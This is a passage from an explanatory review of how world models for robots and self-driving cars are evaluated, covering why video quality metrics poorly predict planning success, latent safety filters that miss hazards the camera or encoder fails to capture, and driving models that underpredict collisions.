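| Sliding door | SVG′, MSE | 22.5 | 1.88 | 90.6 | 58% |
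| Sliding door | SVG′, MSE + LPIPS | 4.9 | 2.06 | 89.7 | 10% |
| Upright block | FitVid, MSE | 20.5 | 1.25 | 94.4 | 50% |
| Upright block | FitVid, MSE + LPIPS | 9.8 | 1.26 | 93.3 | 75% |
| Upright block | FitVid, MSE + 10 × LPIPS | 7.3 | 1.30 | 92.8 | 83% |

In the pushing tasks, FitVid scores better than SVG′ on all three metrics, but SVG′ succeeds more often. On the red button task, the three versions of FitVid have SSIM scores between 97.3 and 97.5, while their success rates range from 32 to 82 per cent. SSIM ranks these versions correctly, but few developers would consider a difference of 0.1 important. SSIM can also rank different networks incorrectly. SVG′ trained on squared error has an SSIM of only 95.3 on this task but succeeds 70 per cent of the time, more often than the FitVid version at 97.4.

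On the sliding door task, adding LPIPS to the loss cut SVG′'s FVD from 22.5 to 4.9, the best value of any model, but its success rate fell from 58 to 10 per cent. On the upright block task, FitVid's FVD improved as its success rose, while its LPIPS and SSIM got slightly worse. Across all six models, the rank correlation between better FVD and higher success, calculated from the published figures, is 0.83 on the block and −0.29 on the door. A developer who trusted FVD because of its results on the block would therefore choose one of the two worst models for the door.

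The desk tasks have about 30 instances each, so a success rate near 50 per cent has a standard error of roughly 9 points if each instance runs once. An error of that size is too small to explain a fall from 82 to 32 per cent, but each result comes from one trained network, and another training run might have done better or worse. Tian and colleagues add that the metrics tracked success better on the blue button, the green button and the drawer, although different metrics sometimes ranked different models first. On the flat block, almost every model succeeded 10 per cent of the time, so there was almost no difference in success for a metric to predict.

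Success rates also depend on the planner. With SVG′ on the pushing tasks, one alternative planner reached 87 per cent and another 48 per cent.

### Why a sharp but impossible prediction misleads a planner

Tian and colleagues show a crisp predicted video in which the sliding door moves by itself. Suppose that 8 of the planner's 800 action sequences would open the door. A blurry model might predict a smeared, half-open door for those eight and a closed door for all the others. Despite the blur, the predictions for those eight would still be closest to the goal image.

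Suppose a sharper model shows a fully open door for those eight sequences, and also for 72 in which the arm never touches the door. All 80 predictions match the goal about equally well, so 72 of the 80 sequences the planner favours would leave the door shut. If the door opened in every prediction, the planner could not use the scores to choose an action.

A test on recordings can miss this error, just as it can miss a driving model that predicts braking regardless of the planned action. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) therefore calls action alignment the missing metric of prediction quality. Action alignment is whether the predicted result follows from the robot's specified action.

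### When the planner's scoring rule is at fault

The way a planner scores its predictions can also weaken the link between prediction accuracy and success. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) compared versions of a latent world model in the TwoRoom environment. One version with a one-step error of 0.116 reached 26 per cent of distant goals, while another with an error of 0.829 reached 80 per cent.

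The accurate model's predictions were good enough for the task. Their error 75 steps ahead was 19 per cent of the error from assuming that nothing moved, and the planner looked only 25 steps ahead. But the planner scored each plan by the squared distance between latent states. This distance stopped growing when the real distance reached about 80 units and shrank beyond 120, so a plan that moved away from a distant goal could get a better score.

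Singh replaced this score with a learned estimate of how many steps separate two images, which raised success from 26 to 98 per cent without retraining the world model. Singh concludes that the most accurate predictor becomes the best planner once the score is sound. The evidence is incomplete, because Singh never tried a new score on the version that had reached 80 per cent. Singh did try the same position-based score on two other versions, and the more accurate one reached 88 per cent of goals, compared with 70 per cent for the other. The experiment covers one toy environment, with one training run per version and 50 trials per result.

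Scores designed for planning can fail as well. *VIScore* (2026) proposes a score that is strongly associated with success overall, but the correlation reverses on a cube-gripping task. Success on that task depends on whether the gripper gets hold of the cube, a yes-or-no event that the score leaves out.

### Visual quality in larger benchmarks

VP2 used small networks and simple scenes. *World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested much larger video generators in a closed loop. The main task was active recognition, in which an agent moves through a simulated building to identify an object that may be partly hidden. The other tasks were finding the place shown in a photograph, answering questions about a building and controlling a robot arm. In every task, the agent used the world model's predictions to choose among several proposed plans.

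The researchers measured visual quality with two networks trained to match human preferences. In active recognition, models with high visual quality did not reliably succeed more often. Success was more closely related to what the researchers call controllability, which is 1 minus the LPIPS distance between the predicted and true views. Despite its name, this is an ordinary prediction score, so the result partly supports measuring prediction error. It suggests that for this task a predicted view should resemble the real one, and that looking attractive is not enough.

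Further training on recorded actions and views raised the generator Wan2.1's success rate from 58.3 to 62.6 per cent in active recognition and from 38.2 to 45.1 per cent in navigation. But the highest success rate in active recognition, 64.8 per cent, came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator steered by text, without such training. With the robot arm, the best world model raised the success rate from 44.5 to 46.5 per cent, or four more successes in 200 trials. The same model raised a weaker starting policy's success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 per cent, so the benefit depended heavily on the starting policy.

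*WorldArena* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 14 world models on 16 video metrics, including sharpness, smoothness of motion and accuracy of depth, and averaged these into one number. This average had a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, 0.600 with the models' value as a source of training data for robot policies, and 0.360 with their success at planning actions.

These last two figures are uncertain because Shang and colleagues tested only six models in each of those roles, on two tasks. With six data points, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.64 to 0.91 for a correlation of 0.360, and from about −0.41 to 0.95 for 0.600, so the planning link could be strong or absent. No model averaged above 21 per cent success over the two tasks, whereas an ordinary robot policy reached 77 and 66 per cent.

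*WorldArena 2.0* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, added predictions of touch. When the robot had to insert a plug, a model with a tactile SSIM of 0.456 never succeeded, while one with 0.278 succeeded 70 per cent of the time. Jin and colleagues cite this as evidence that neither PSNR nor SSIM rises steadily with success. On this task, however, PSNR ranked the three models in order of success rate, which was zero at 13.4 dB, 70 per cent at 14.0 dB and 100 per cent at 21.3 dB. On the other task, lifting a bottle, all three failed every time, including the model with the best scores on both metrics.

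*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest positive result for visual metrics. It analysed models that more than 100 teams submitted to a public competition. Policies acted inside each model, and people graded the resulting videos from 0 to 3. Metrics of visual fidelity had an average correlation of 0.78 with these grades. Part of this agreement is built into the grading scale, which gives a video with the right outcome a 3 if it looks good and a 2 if it doesn't. Two measures of stable appearance had correlations of −0.45 and −0.42 with the grades. Ma and colleagues explain that a static video scores well on both measures even though it doesn't respond to any action.

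### Success inside the model and in reality

Some recent world models are much better at predicting how often a policy will succeed. In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran three policies on four tasks, both on a real robot and inside their model. Across the 12 policy-task pairs, the success rates in the model and on the robot had a correlation of 0.95. For two other world models, Ctrl-World and Cosmos 3 Nano, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.67.

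This does not contradict the VP2 results, because the comparison is between success rates. An accurate image of the table is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to get the outcome right. ProWorld also beat Ctrl-World on pixel error in a separate test, with a normalised PSNR of 62.6 against 46.4, so in this pair the better predictor was also better for testing policies.

Unlike many video models, ProWorld predicts both images from several cameras and the robot's own state, such as its joint positions, and feeds both back to the policy. Before the test, the researchers also fine-tuned it on recordings from the same robot and tasks. They describe this step only for ProWorld, so unequal preparation may account for part of its lead.

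One-tenth of the fine-tuning data consisted of simulated failures, such as a gripper that closes beside an object and lifts nothing. These failures barely changed the correlation, which was already 0.93 without them. They had more effect on the fitted line between the real success rate $x$ and the rate inside the model $y$, both in per cent:

$$\text{without failures: } y = 0.76x + 18.41, \qquad \text{with failures: } y = 0.82x + 10.53 .$$

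According to these lines, a policy that never succeeds in reality would appear to succeed 18 per cent of the time in the first model and 11 per cent in the second. ProWorld overestimates real success rates below about 58 per cent and underestimates those above it. Correlation does not measure this error, because it stays the same when every value is shifted or rescaled in the same way.

Other experiments found that models can overrate or underrate policies. In *DreamTrue* (2026), baseline models often showed a completed task after a grasp that had failed, which made weak policies look better. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares eight policies in a world model and in a conventional simulator. Its own model's results had a correlation of 0.99 with the simulator's and an average error of 2.8 percentage points. A comparison model still had a correlation of 0.91, although it underrated the three best policies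 by 12 to 18 points. The policies' success rates ranged from 29 to 85 per cent, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

Pooling several tasks can have the same effect. If some tasks are easy for every policy and others are hard, a model that predicts only how hard each task is will get a high correlation, even if it cannot rank the policies within a task. *WorldFailBench* (2026) instead calculates correlations among five policies within each task and then averages them. The best world model reached an average correlation of 0.597, and its agreement was weaker still on particular kinds of failure.

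### Task success is not safety

All these robot experiments count completed tasks. In VP2, a trial succeeds if the simulator's state meets the goal at the end. An arm can knock over a glass on its way to the button and still succeed, but it will probably fail if it stops to avoid someone's hand. The planner's scoring rule contains only the goal, so avoiding the glass or the hand doesn't improve a plan's score. Driving studies come closer to measuring safety when they count collisions as well as progress along the route.

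Suppose one policy completes 90 per cent of its tasks and stops harmlessly in the rest, while another completes 95 per cent and injures someone in the remaining 5. Even if a world model predicts both success rates perfectly, ranking the policies by those rates will put the dangerous one first. A small number of real trials may not reveal the danger. The ProWorld study used 200 real runs for 12 pairs of policy and task, or about 17 per pair. A policy that injures someone in 5 per cent of its runs has a 42 per cent chance of completing 17 runs without injuring anyone.

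## What if the model never represents the dangerous quantity?

A planner can avoid a harm only if something in the predicted future changes with it. Pans at 70 and 75 degrees look almost the same in colour video, so a model trained on it may not represent the difference. A pedestrian can be visible in the image but missing from the latent state, because such a small object contributes little to an image loss or because the training objective doesn't compare images at all. Different training may recover information that the encoder discarded, but if the camera never recorded it, the robot needs another sensor or more caution.

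### What a latent safety filter does

Much of the evidence comes from latent safety filters. These filters use the latent state of a world model to check each action a robot's policy proposes, and replace any that look too dangerous. Designers first train a classifier $\ell(z)$ on labelled recordings to give positive values for safe latent states and negative values for unsafe ones.

An action can be dangerous long before anything has gone wrong, so the filter also has to look ahead. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, describe the usual method, a value function that satisfies

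$$V(z) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\},$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. $V$ is the smallest safety margin the robot will pass through if it acts as safely as possible from now on. Suppose a pan on a hotplate has a margin of 0.3 now, and $V(z')$ is −0.2 if the robot leaves it there and 0.1 if the robot lifts it. Then $V = \min(0.3, 0.1) = 0.1$, so the robot can still prevent overheating, but only by lifting. Below zero, no action helps.

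The filter leaves the policy in control as long as the value of the next state stays above a threshold, and otherwise switches to a fallback policy. Both the value function and the fallback policy are learned by reinforcement learning inside the world model, so they inherit its mistakes. If the model predicts harmless results for harmful actions, the filter overestimates their safety and intervenes too late.

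Model-predictive shielding is a simpler version without a value function. It runs the policy's next few actions through the world model and switches to a prepared fallback, such as stopping, if the highest predicted probability of failure reaches a threshold.

### Heat that a colour camera cannot measure

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested such filters on a real robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax had to stay at or below 72°C. They trained one world model on colour video and another on colour and infrared video, using 180 recordings in which a person moved the arm up and down. They also used the infrared images to label overheating. The policy under test left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift the pan before the wax overheated.

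With the infrared camera, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. With colour video alone, it failed in 17 of 20 (85 per cent). With only 20 trials, the 95 per cent interval for that failure rate runs from 61 to 96 per cent, but the difference between the filters is far too large to be due to chance.

The colour-only filter intervened at about 69°C on average, but its fallback policy usually left the pan where it was. Its world model had not learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, so a policy trained inside it gained little by lifting. The model forecast overheating where none occurred in 15 per cent of test predictions, compared with 0.4 per cent for the model with infrared. In one recording, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan off the heat.

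Kim and colleagues use the term "estimation gap" for this situation, in which the observations don't show whether the robot is currently violating the safety constraint. They also built a simulated version, in which a vehicle starts on a hot patch of floor and must leave before it overheats. Infrared images show its temperature throughout, but in the colour images it looks burnt only after it has left the patch. The filter trained with infrared drove the vehicle off the patch. The colour-only filter learned to stop there, where the vehicle overheats without ever looking burnt. A model could predict every colour image of the stationary vehicle perfectly and still lead the filter to the wrong decision.

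### A spill that comes as a surprise

In the second robot experiment, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A spill of more than five grains counted as a failure. The camera could see grains once they left the bottle, but not whether the bottle was full. One world model received only colour video, and the other also received readings from a touch sensor on the robot's finger, which can register the weight of the rice.

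The researchers ran 50 trials with a full bottle and recorded the predicted probability of a spill just before each one happened. The colour-only model predicted a probability below 20 per cent for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once. The colour-only model therefore has a prediction gap, since it can detect a spill afterwards but can't reliably predict one.

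The bottle's hidden contents may not fully explain these low forecasts. Half of the 650 training recordings used a full bottle, so a well-calibrated forecast would be near 50 per cent for a pour steep enough that it would certainly empty a full bottle. Uncertainty about when the rice would start to fall could lower that figure, but forecasts below 20 per cent suggest that the model was also poorly calibrated.

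Overall accuracy barely reflected the difference between the two models. Given three real images and a sequence of actions, the colour-only model classified 98.2 per cent of the predicted outcomes correctly and the model with touch 98.5 per cent, presumably because most of the test cases were easy. In the few cases where the models disagreed, the one with touch was right about 75 per cent of the time.

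### How 87 per cent accuracy can hide a blind spot

To find estimation gaps before a robot acts, Kim and colleagues measure how much an image reveals about the safety label. They train a linear classifier, called a probe, on the encoder's output and test whether it can tell safe images from unsafe ones. For the wax, the probe classified 87 per cent of colour images correctly.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test images show overheated wax, about the same share as in the study's test of predicted outcomes. A probe that correctly classifies 838 of the 900 safe images and 32 of the 100 unsafe ones is 87 per cent accurate, but it misses 68 of the unsafe images. A rule that always answers "safe" would be 90 per cent accurate and miss all 100.

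Balanced accuracy removes the advantage of the larger group by averaging the two recognition rates:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{838}{900} + \tfrac{32}{100}\right) \approx 0.63 .$$

That is also the balanced accuracy Kim and colleagues report for colour images of the wax. Guessing gives 0.50.

Their main diagnostic is mutual information, the amount by which an image $X$ reduces uncertainty about the safety label $Y$:

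$$I(Y;X) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about $Y$ before seeing the image, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The remaining uncertainty is hard to calculate, so the researchers replace it with the probe's average logarithmic error, which in expectation is at least as large. Subtracting this error from $H(Y)$ therefore gives a lower bound on how much the image reveals about $Y$. Dividing by $H(Y)$ puts the result on a scale from 0, where the image reveals nothing about $Y$, to 1, where it determines $Y$ completely.

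| Task and input | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Share of uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 87.0% | 62.6% | 0.22 |
| Wax, infrared | 96.9% | 98.3% | 0.80 |
| Wax, both | 97.9% | 98.8% | 0.85 |
| Rice, colour | 99.4% | 98.8% | 0.96 |
| Rice, touch | 83.8% | 68.7% | 0.22 |

Kim and colleagues argue that mutual information separates colour from infrared more sharply than either plain or balanced accuracy. The difference from balanced accuracy is largely one of scale, because a balanced accuracy of 62.6 per cent is only a quarter of the way from guessing to a perfect score. Either mutual information or balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem that plain accuracy hid.

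Colour video scores 0.96 on the test for rice and passes, because the grains are visible once they have spilled. The diagnostic concerns the present, so it can't detect a prediction gap. It also reads the encoder's output rather than the image, so a low value may mean that the camera didn't record the useful information or that the encoder discarded it. Training a second classifier directly on the labelled images would help tell which.

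### Repairs and what they cost

A robot may need the extra sensor only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The colour images still revealed little about the current temperature (0.15 on the same scale), but the model's predictions of safe and unsafe outcomes improved to about halfway between those of the other two models. The model had learned that lifting the pan helps, but not exactly when to do it. Its filter intervened at about 67°C on average, compared with 71°C for the filter that had the infrared camera, and the intervention temperature varied much more from trial to trial.

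For the rice, they used conformal calibration to make the filter stricter without changing the model. They ranked the 50 recorded spills by the failure probability the model had given each one and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest value. The filter will let through at most about 12 per cent of future spills if they resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 0.24 for the model with touch and 0.02 for the colour-only model.

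After calibration, both filters let 7 of 50 full bottles spill. With empty bottles, which can't spill, the filter with touch allowed 30 of 50 pours, while the colour-only filter allowed 9. The colour-only filter had become safer by stopping most pours, because it still couldn't tell a full bottle from an empty one.

Another approach is to compare each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes a moment later, and to become more cautious when they differ. Cao and Bansal tried this with a simulated car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. An older filter relied on disagreement among several predictors, but they all made the same wrong prediction, and the car crashed. The latent prediction error rose sharply on the patch, so the new filter assumed the worst latent state within the range of recent errors and steered the car away in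 time. Prediction error was a useful warning here because the latent state contained the car's position. Comparing predicted and computed latent states cannot reveal that the wax is getting hotter if neither contains its temperature.

### Small objects that reconstruction loses

An encoder can discard a hazard that the camera recorded clearly. Many world models learn their latent states by reconstructing the image, and small objects contribute little to the average error. In the Dreamer family, a widely used series of such models, the loss also penalizes information in the latent state that the model could not have predicted from the previous state.

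Suppose a small object covers 9 pixels, each with three colour values that differ from the background by 0.3. With the usual Gaussian image loss, half the squared error, reconstructing the object correctly lowers the loss by $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 27 \times 0.3^2 \approx 1.2$ units per frame. If the object can jump to any of 100 places between frames, recording its position adds $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ units when the penalty on stored information has full weight. The training loss is therefore lower if the model leaves the object out.

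Models can also fail to represent objects that stay still, even though a still object's position needs to be encoded only once. In *Masked World Models for Visual Control*, Seo, Hafner and colleagues (2022) examined a simulated task in which a robot arm has to reach a red block whose position changes from trial to trial. The predictions of DreamerV2, a leading world model at the time, failed to capture the block's position, and the robot succeeded in fewer than 20 per cent of trials. Seo and colleagues attribute this to training the encoder and the dynamics together, which forces a trade-off between visual detail and predictability.

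Their own system first trains an image encoder by hiding 75 per cent of its intermediate features and reconstructing the picture from the rest, while also training it to predict the reward. A separate dynamics model then predicts the encoder's output. This raised success to more than 80 per cent. DreamerV2 also learned to predict rewards, so access to the reward does not explain the gain. But the new dynamics model omitted the blue and orange blocks, which did not matter for the task, even though the encoder had kept them. If one of those blocks had been an obstacle that the reward ignored, a planner using the dynamics model would have received no warning of it.

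### Choosing what to reconstruct

Developers can change the target so that small objects count for more. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) give their model the whole image but have it reconstruct only the parts inside a mask, such as the robot arm and the object it handles. The rest of the target is blank and easy to predict, so the object makes up more of the remaining error. The masks come from the simulator, or from a segmentation network adapted with one to ten labelled images. The robot does not need them after training.

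On simulated tasks with distracting videos in the background, this method learned faster and usually performed better than four earlier ones, with the largest advantage when objects were small. But a person has to choose what is relevant, and the researchers probably left something out. For a running cheetah, they included the animal but not the ground, and the cheetah ran more slowly than one trained on whole images without distractions. They suspect that the model needed the ground to predict contact with the feet. Such omissions could be dangerous outside simulation. The distracting videos showed cars driving, and a delivery robot trained with the same kind of mask would learn to ignore traffic.

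Errors in the masks also carry over to the model. When the segmentation network missed parts of the cheetah, ordinary training reproduced the gaps and the average score was 486. The score rose to 619 when the researchers excluded pixels that a second predictor marked as relevant but the mask left out.

*TaskSense* replaces the list with a mask that the model learns. It divides the image into an 8-by-8 grid and uses the previous latent state to decide how much of each cell reaches the encoder. A penalty keeps the mask small. The model must also infer the robot's last action from the change between two images, which keeps the mask from going blank. For the cheetah, the learned mask kept the legs and suppressed the torso and background. The paper acknowledges that features which reveal the robot's actions may differ from those that matter for its long-term reward. For example, a pedestrian waiting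 at the kerb matters for safe driving but doesn't help the model estimate how hard the car just braked.

### A model can be exact about reward and miss a hazard

A more radical approach drops the images and requires only that the model get the reward right. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what this means through the Bellman operator. For a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ that assigns a value to every state,

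$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, v(s') \,\big],$$

which is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if this calculation gives the same result in both for every policy and function in the set. As the set grows, fewer models qualify. If it contains all policies and all functions, only a perfect model of the environment remains.

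The researchers later relaxed the requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), where a model only has to predict the correct total reward for each policy. If it does so for every policy, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. The model can then assign any behaviour to variables that don't affect the reward. Grimm and colleagues give the background of an image as an example, but a hazard can also be such a variable.

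Suppose a kitchen robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup and loses 1 point per step. The short route takes three steps and passes a stove, where the robot has a 30 per cent chance of knocking over a hot pan. The long route takes five steps and avoids the stove. A spill neither delays the delivery nor changes the reward. In the model, the pan never moves.

| | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
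| Real chance of a spill | 30% | 0% |
| Chance of a spill in the model | 0% | 0% |
| Real reward | 7 | 5 |
| Reward in the model | 7 | 5 |
| Real reward if each spill costs 20 points | 1 | 5 |
| Reward in the model after the same change | 7 | 5 |

The model predicts every reward exactly, and it correctly recommends the short route for the reward as written. After the developers add a penalty of 20 points, the short route is worth $7 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1$, but the model still predicts 7. Any penalty above about 6.7 points makes the long route the better choice, but the model will never recommend it. A safety filter added to the same latent state would also fail, because that state need not contain the pan.

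If the reward had included the penalty from the start, value equivalence would have required the model to predict the spill, however few pixels the pan covers. This is an advantage over pixel error. But in practice, reward is a weak training signal, especially for events as rare as accidents. Seo and colleagues found that predicting reward helped considerably when combined with image reconstruction, and most developers use some such combination.

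### Perfect latent prediction without the unstable part

Many recent world models, known as joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), have the next latent state as their main prediction target, rather than images or rewards. An encoder could make this prediction trivial by mapping every image to the same latent state, so developers add a training term that keeps the latent states apart. One such term, SIGReg, pushes them towards a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction.

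A controller most needs information about a system's unstable modes, the parts of its motion that grow unless something corrects them, like the tilt of a pole balanced on a cart. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) prove in a lemma that, for some systems, the prediction loss and SIGReg can both reach their minimum while the encoder discards every unstable mode.

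The construction works with two variables. Let $u$ be unstable, $s$ stable and $a$ the action:

$$u' = 2u + a, \qquad s' = 0.5\,s + a .$$

Suppose the latent state is a single number, and the encoder sets $z = s$. The predictor $z' = 0.5z + a$ is then exactly right at every step. If $s$ follows a standard normal distribution in the recordings, SIGReg is also at its minimum. But the latent state contains no information about $u$. If $s$ is 0 and $u$ is 0.01, a controller that steers $z$ to zero applies no correction, and ten steps later $u$ has grown to 10.24. An encoder that kept $u$ could also allow perfect latent predictions, so the prediction loss does not favour it.

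To fix this, Toso and colleagues train another network to recover the robot's actions from the first and last latent states of a short sequence. They prove that, for linear systems and sufficiently varied actions, if the network recovers the actions exactly, the encoder has kept every direction in which those actions can move the system. One step is not enough in the example, because the network can recover the action from $s$ alone, using $a = z' - 0.5z$. Over two steps, the network must recover two actions, which takes two numbers, so the encoder must keep both $u$ and $s$.

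The guarantee covers only what the robot can influence. For example, the system could have a third variable $b$, the position of a bystander, which changes as $b' = 0.8b$ whatever the robot does. If the latent state can hold only two numbers, it must encode $u$ and $s$ to recover two actions exactly, which leaves no room for $b$. Exact recovery is also unrealistic when a long sequence contains more action values than the latent state has numbers, so in practice the loss only encourages the encoder to keep the right directions.

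The experiments support the remedy, though less strongly than the lemma might suggest. In a simulated cart-and-pole task, a standard linear controller calculated from the model kept the pole upright in all ten trials with action recovery and in none of ten with SIGReg. But two other planners succeeded in at least nine of ten trials with the SIGReg models, so those encoders can't have lost the tilt entirely. The difference was larger on a two-legged walker, which a planner moved 9.15 metres on average with action recovery and at most 0.66 metres without, compared with 14.43 metres when it planned with the real simulator.

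### The case for keeping pixels

Masks, rewards and action recovery all depend on a prior judgement about what matters. Pixel prediction doesn't require a list of hazards, because its target includes everything the camera recorded, even a pan that isn't part of any reward or a bystander whom the robot cannot move. If developers discover a new hazard after training, they can look for it in the predicted images, or train a classifier to detect it from the latent state, provided the encoder has kept that information.

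Results from *TaskSense* give this argument some support. On six standard simulated tasks with plain backgrounds, DreamerV3, which reconstructs whole images, averaged 777, while the version with the learned mask averaged 708. The paper describes the two as matched, but on one task, making a two-legged figure run, the mask reduced the score from 724 to 474. When the photograph behind the figure changed at every step, DreamerV3 scored 397 and the masked version scored 490. Reconstructing whole images seems to hurt performance little in simple scenes but considerably in cluttered ones, which include most streets.

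The wax experiment also supports reconstructing pixels, since the fix for the colour-only model was to reconstruct thermal images as well. What the image shows matters as much as whether the model has to reconstruct it. Pixel loss still doesn't ensure that a model represents small hazards. Ikram, Christ and colleagues warn in *Small features matter* that it may favour irrelevant features over minor but important ones.

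Developers can avoid part of this dilemma by leaving the planner's latent state unchanged and training a separate safety encoder on the original images. The safety encoder can recover information that the first encoder dropped, but not information that the camera didn't record.

### How much caution a poor latent state forces on a filter

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, compared this arrangement with two others. To measure how many safe moves a poor latent state would make a filter refuse, they first sorted recorded moves into cells, grouping moves with similar latent states and similar actions. A filter that makes one decision per cell can't refuse a dangerous move without refusing every other move in the cell. The "overlap" is the share of safe moves that are in cells with at least one dangerous move.

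Suppose one cell holds 60 safe moves, and another holds 40 safe moves and one dangerous one. The overlap is 40 per cent. To refuse the dangerous move, the filter must also refuse the 40 safe moves in the same cell, but it can accept the first cell without risk. The overlap is therefore the smallest share of safe moves that such a filter must refuse if it accepts none of the recorded dangerous moves.

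The test was a simulated maze in which a planner pushed a ball to a goal. A block stood in a random place in each episode. The encoders received the ball's position and speed as numbers, but the block appeared only in the images. A move was dangerous if the ball touched a wall or the block during the move or while braking afterwards.

The first filter used the planner's own latent state. The second used a version of the same model that was also trained to predict the safety labels. The third used a separate encoder trained only on safety. Conformal calibration set each filter to accept about 2 per cent of dangerous moves.

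| Latent state used by the filter | Overlap | Safe moves refused | Dangerous moves accepted where the block was the cause | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Planner's, also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The planner's encoder had discarded almost all information about the block. The researchers made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where the block stood, so that the same move was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. The filter on the planner's latent state gave both scenes the same answer in every pair, while the filter with its own encoder distinguished the scenes in 86 per cent of pairs. The planner's encoder had been trained with the action recovery of Toso and colleagues. We would expect it to fail in this way from the bystander example, because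 the pushes can be worked out from the ball's position and speed alone.

When the researchers counted all dangerous moves together, all three filters met the 2 per cent target, within sampling error. This average hid the fact that the filter using the planner's latent state let through 15 per cent of block collisions. Most of the danger in the recordings came from walls, which never move, so the ball's position was enough to predict that danger.

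The overlap depends on cell size. Doubling the number of cells for the latent state reduced it to about 85 per cent for the planner's encoder and 37 per cent for the separate encoder. A real filter can also distinguish between states within a cell, which is why the filters refused far fewer safe moves than you would expect from the overlap. The ranking of the designs is more informative than the exact percentages, although it comes from one maze and one world model.

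Without a filter, the planner reached 72 per cent of the reachable goals, but 48 per cent of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder kept that success rate and cut collisions to 7 per cent. The other two filters had fewer collisions, at 4 and 1 per cent, largely because they left the ball stranded in more than 60 per cent of the episodes with a reachable goal. The calibration used random moves from the recordings, so its 2 per cent limit is not guaranteed to hold for moves a planner selects.

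## Do learned models predict accidents and failures?

A model may predict that nothing bad will happen even if its latent state contains a hazard. Researchers can test for this by giving a model a situation that ended in a crash or a dropped cup, letting it predict what follows, and checking whether the prediction ends the same way. Most of the models tested predict too many safe or successful endings, an error known as optimism bias. Training on failures reduces this bias, but can also make a model predict failures that don't happen.

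### Half a second before a crash

*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests driving models on 100 dashcam videos from MM-AU, a collection of accident recordings. In each video, the car with the camera is about to collide. The model receives one image and the path the car actually took, but must predict how other road users will move. It generates 25 frames, covering about four seconds. Predictions start roughly 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before impact.

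Two published models, Vista and GEM, seldom predicted the collision from any of these starting points. Starting half a second before the collision, Vista predicted it in 9 per cent of scenes and GEM in 12 per cent. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers only 7 metres in that time, so uncertainty about the distant future can't explain these misses. The researchers' own neutral world model predicted the collision in 86 per cent of scenes.

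They attribute the difference to survivorship bias in the training data. Drivers usually react in time to avoid a crash, so recordings in which another car cuts in nearly always end safely, and a model trained on them learns to expect a safe ending. The neutral model learned from routine city driving and MM-AU accident videos, and crashes made up 41 per cent of its training samples.

The researchers also examined how the videos from Vista and GEM avoided the collision. Most often, the car with the camera left the path it had been given, for example by stopping early. In other videos the gap never closed, because the other vehicle moved at the same speed or the whole scene froze. These two errors accounted for nearly two-thirds of the scenes for both models. In the rest of the collision-free videos, the other road user changed course or speed, or faded from view. For example, in one recording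 a van crosses the road and collides with the car, but the van vanishes in Vista's video and the car stops in GEM's.

If the car in a model's prediction leaves the path it was given, it misleads a planner in the same way as a model that ignores its action input. When the planner tests holding speed but the model predicts a car that brakes, the planner scores holding speed by the result of braking.

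### Why video scores missed the difference

The researchers also compared the models' videos of routine driving using FVD and two similar metrics: FID, which compares sets of single frames, and JEDi, which compares sets of videos using features from a newer network. The neutral model's scores were comparable to or better than those of Vista and GEM on all three. A developer couldn't tell from such scores that one model predicts at least seven times as many of the real collisions as the others, because the routine clips contain no crashes and being unable to predict one doesn't hurt a model's score.

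A model could also detect every collision by predicting a crash in every clip, so the researchers tested for false alarms on 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes, a dataset of ordinary city driving. The neutral model predicted a false collision in 8 per cent of the MM-AU clips, compared with 2 per cent for Vista and GEM. On nuScenes, no model exceeded 1 per cent. The neutral model had therefore not simply learned to predict a crash in all dashcam footage.

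However, these false collision rates come from easy cases, since the uneventful MM-AU clips show the road before anything unusual happens. A model that predicted a crash whenever another vehicle was very close could do well on both kinds of clip. A harder test would use near misses, which look dangerous but end safely. Even a low rate can be a problem in ordinary traffic, where crashes are rare. If one situation in 10,000 leads to a crash, a rate of 1 per cent produces about 100 false predictions for each real crash.

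The accident test has other weaknesses. People judged by eye whether each generated video showed a collision, though they did not know which model had produced it. The test videos were new to the neutral model, but they came from the same collection as its accident training videos, which may have given it an advantage over Vista and GEM.

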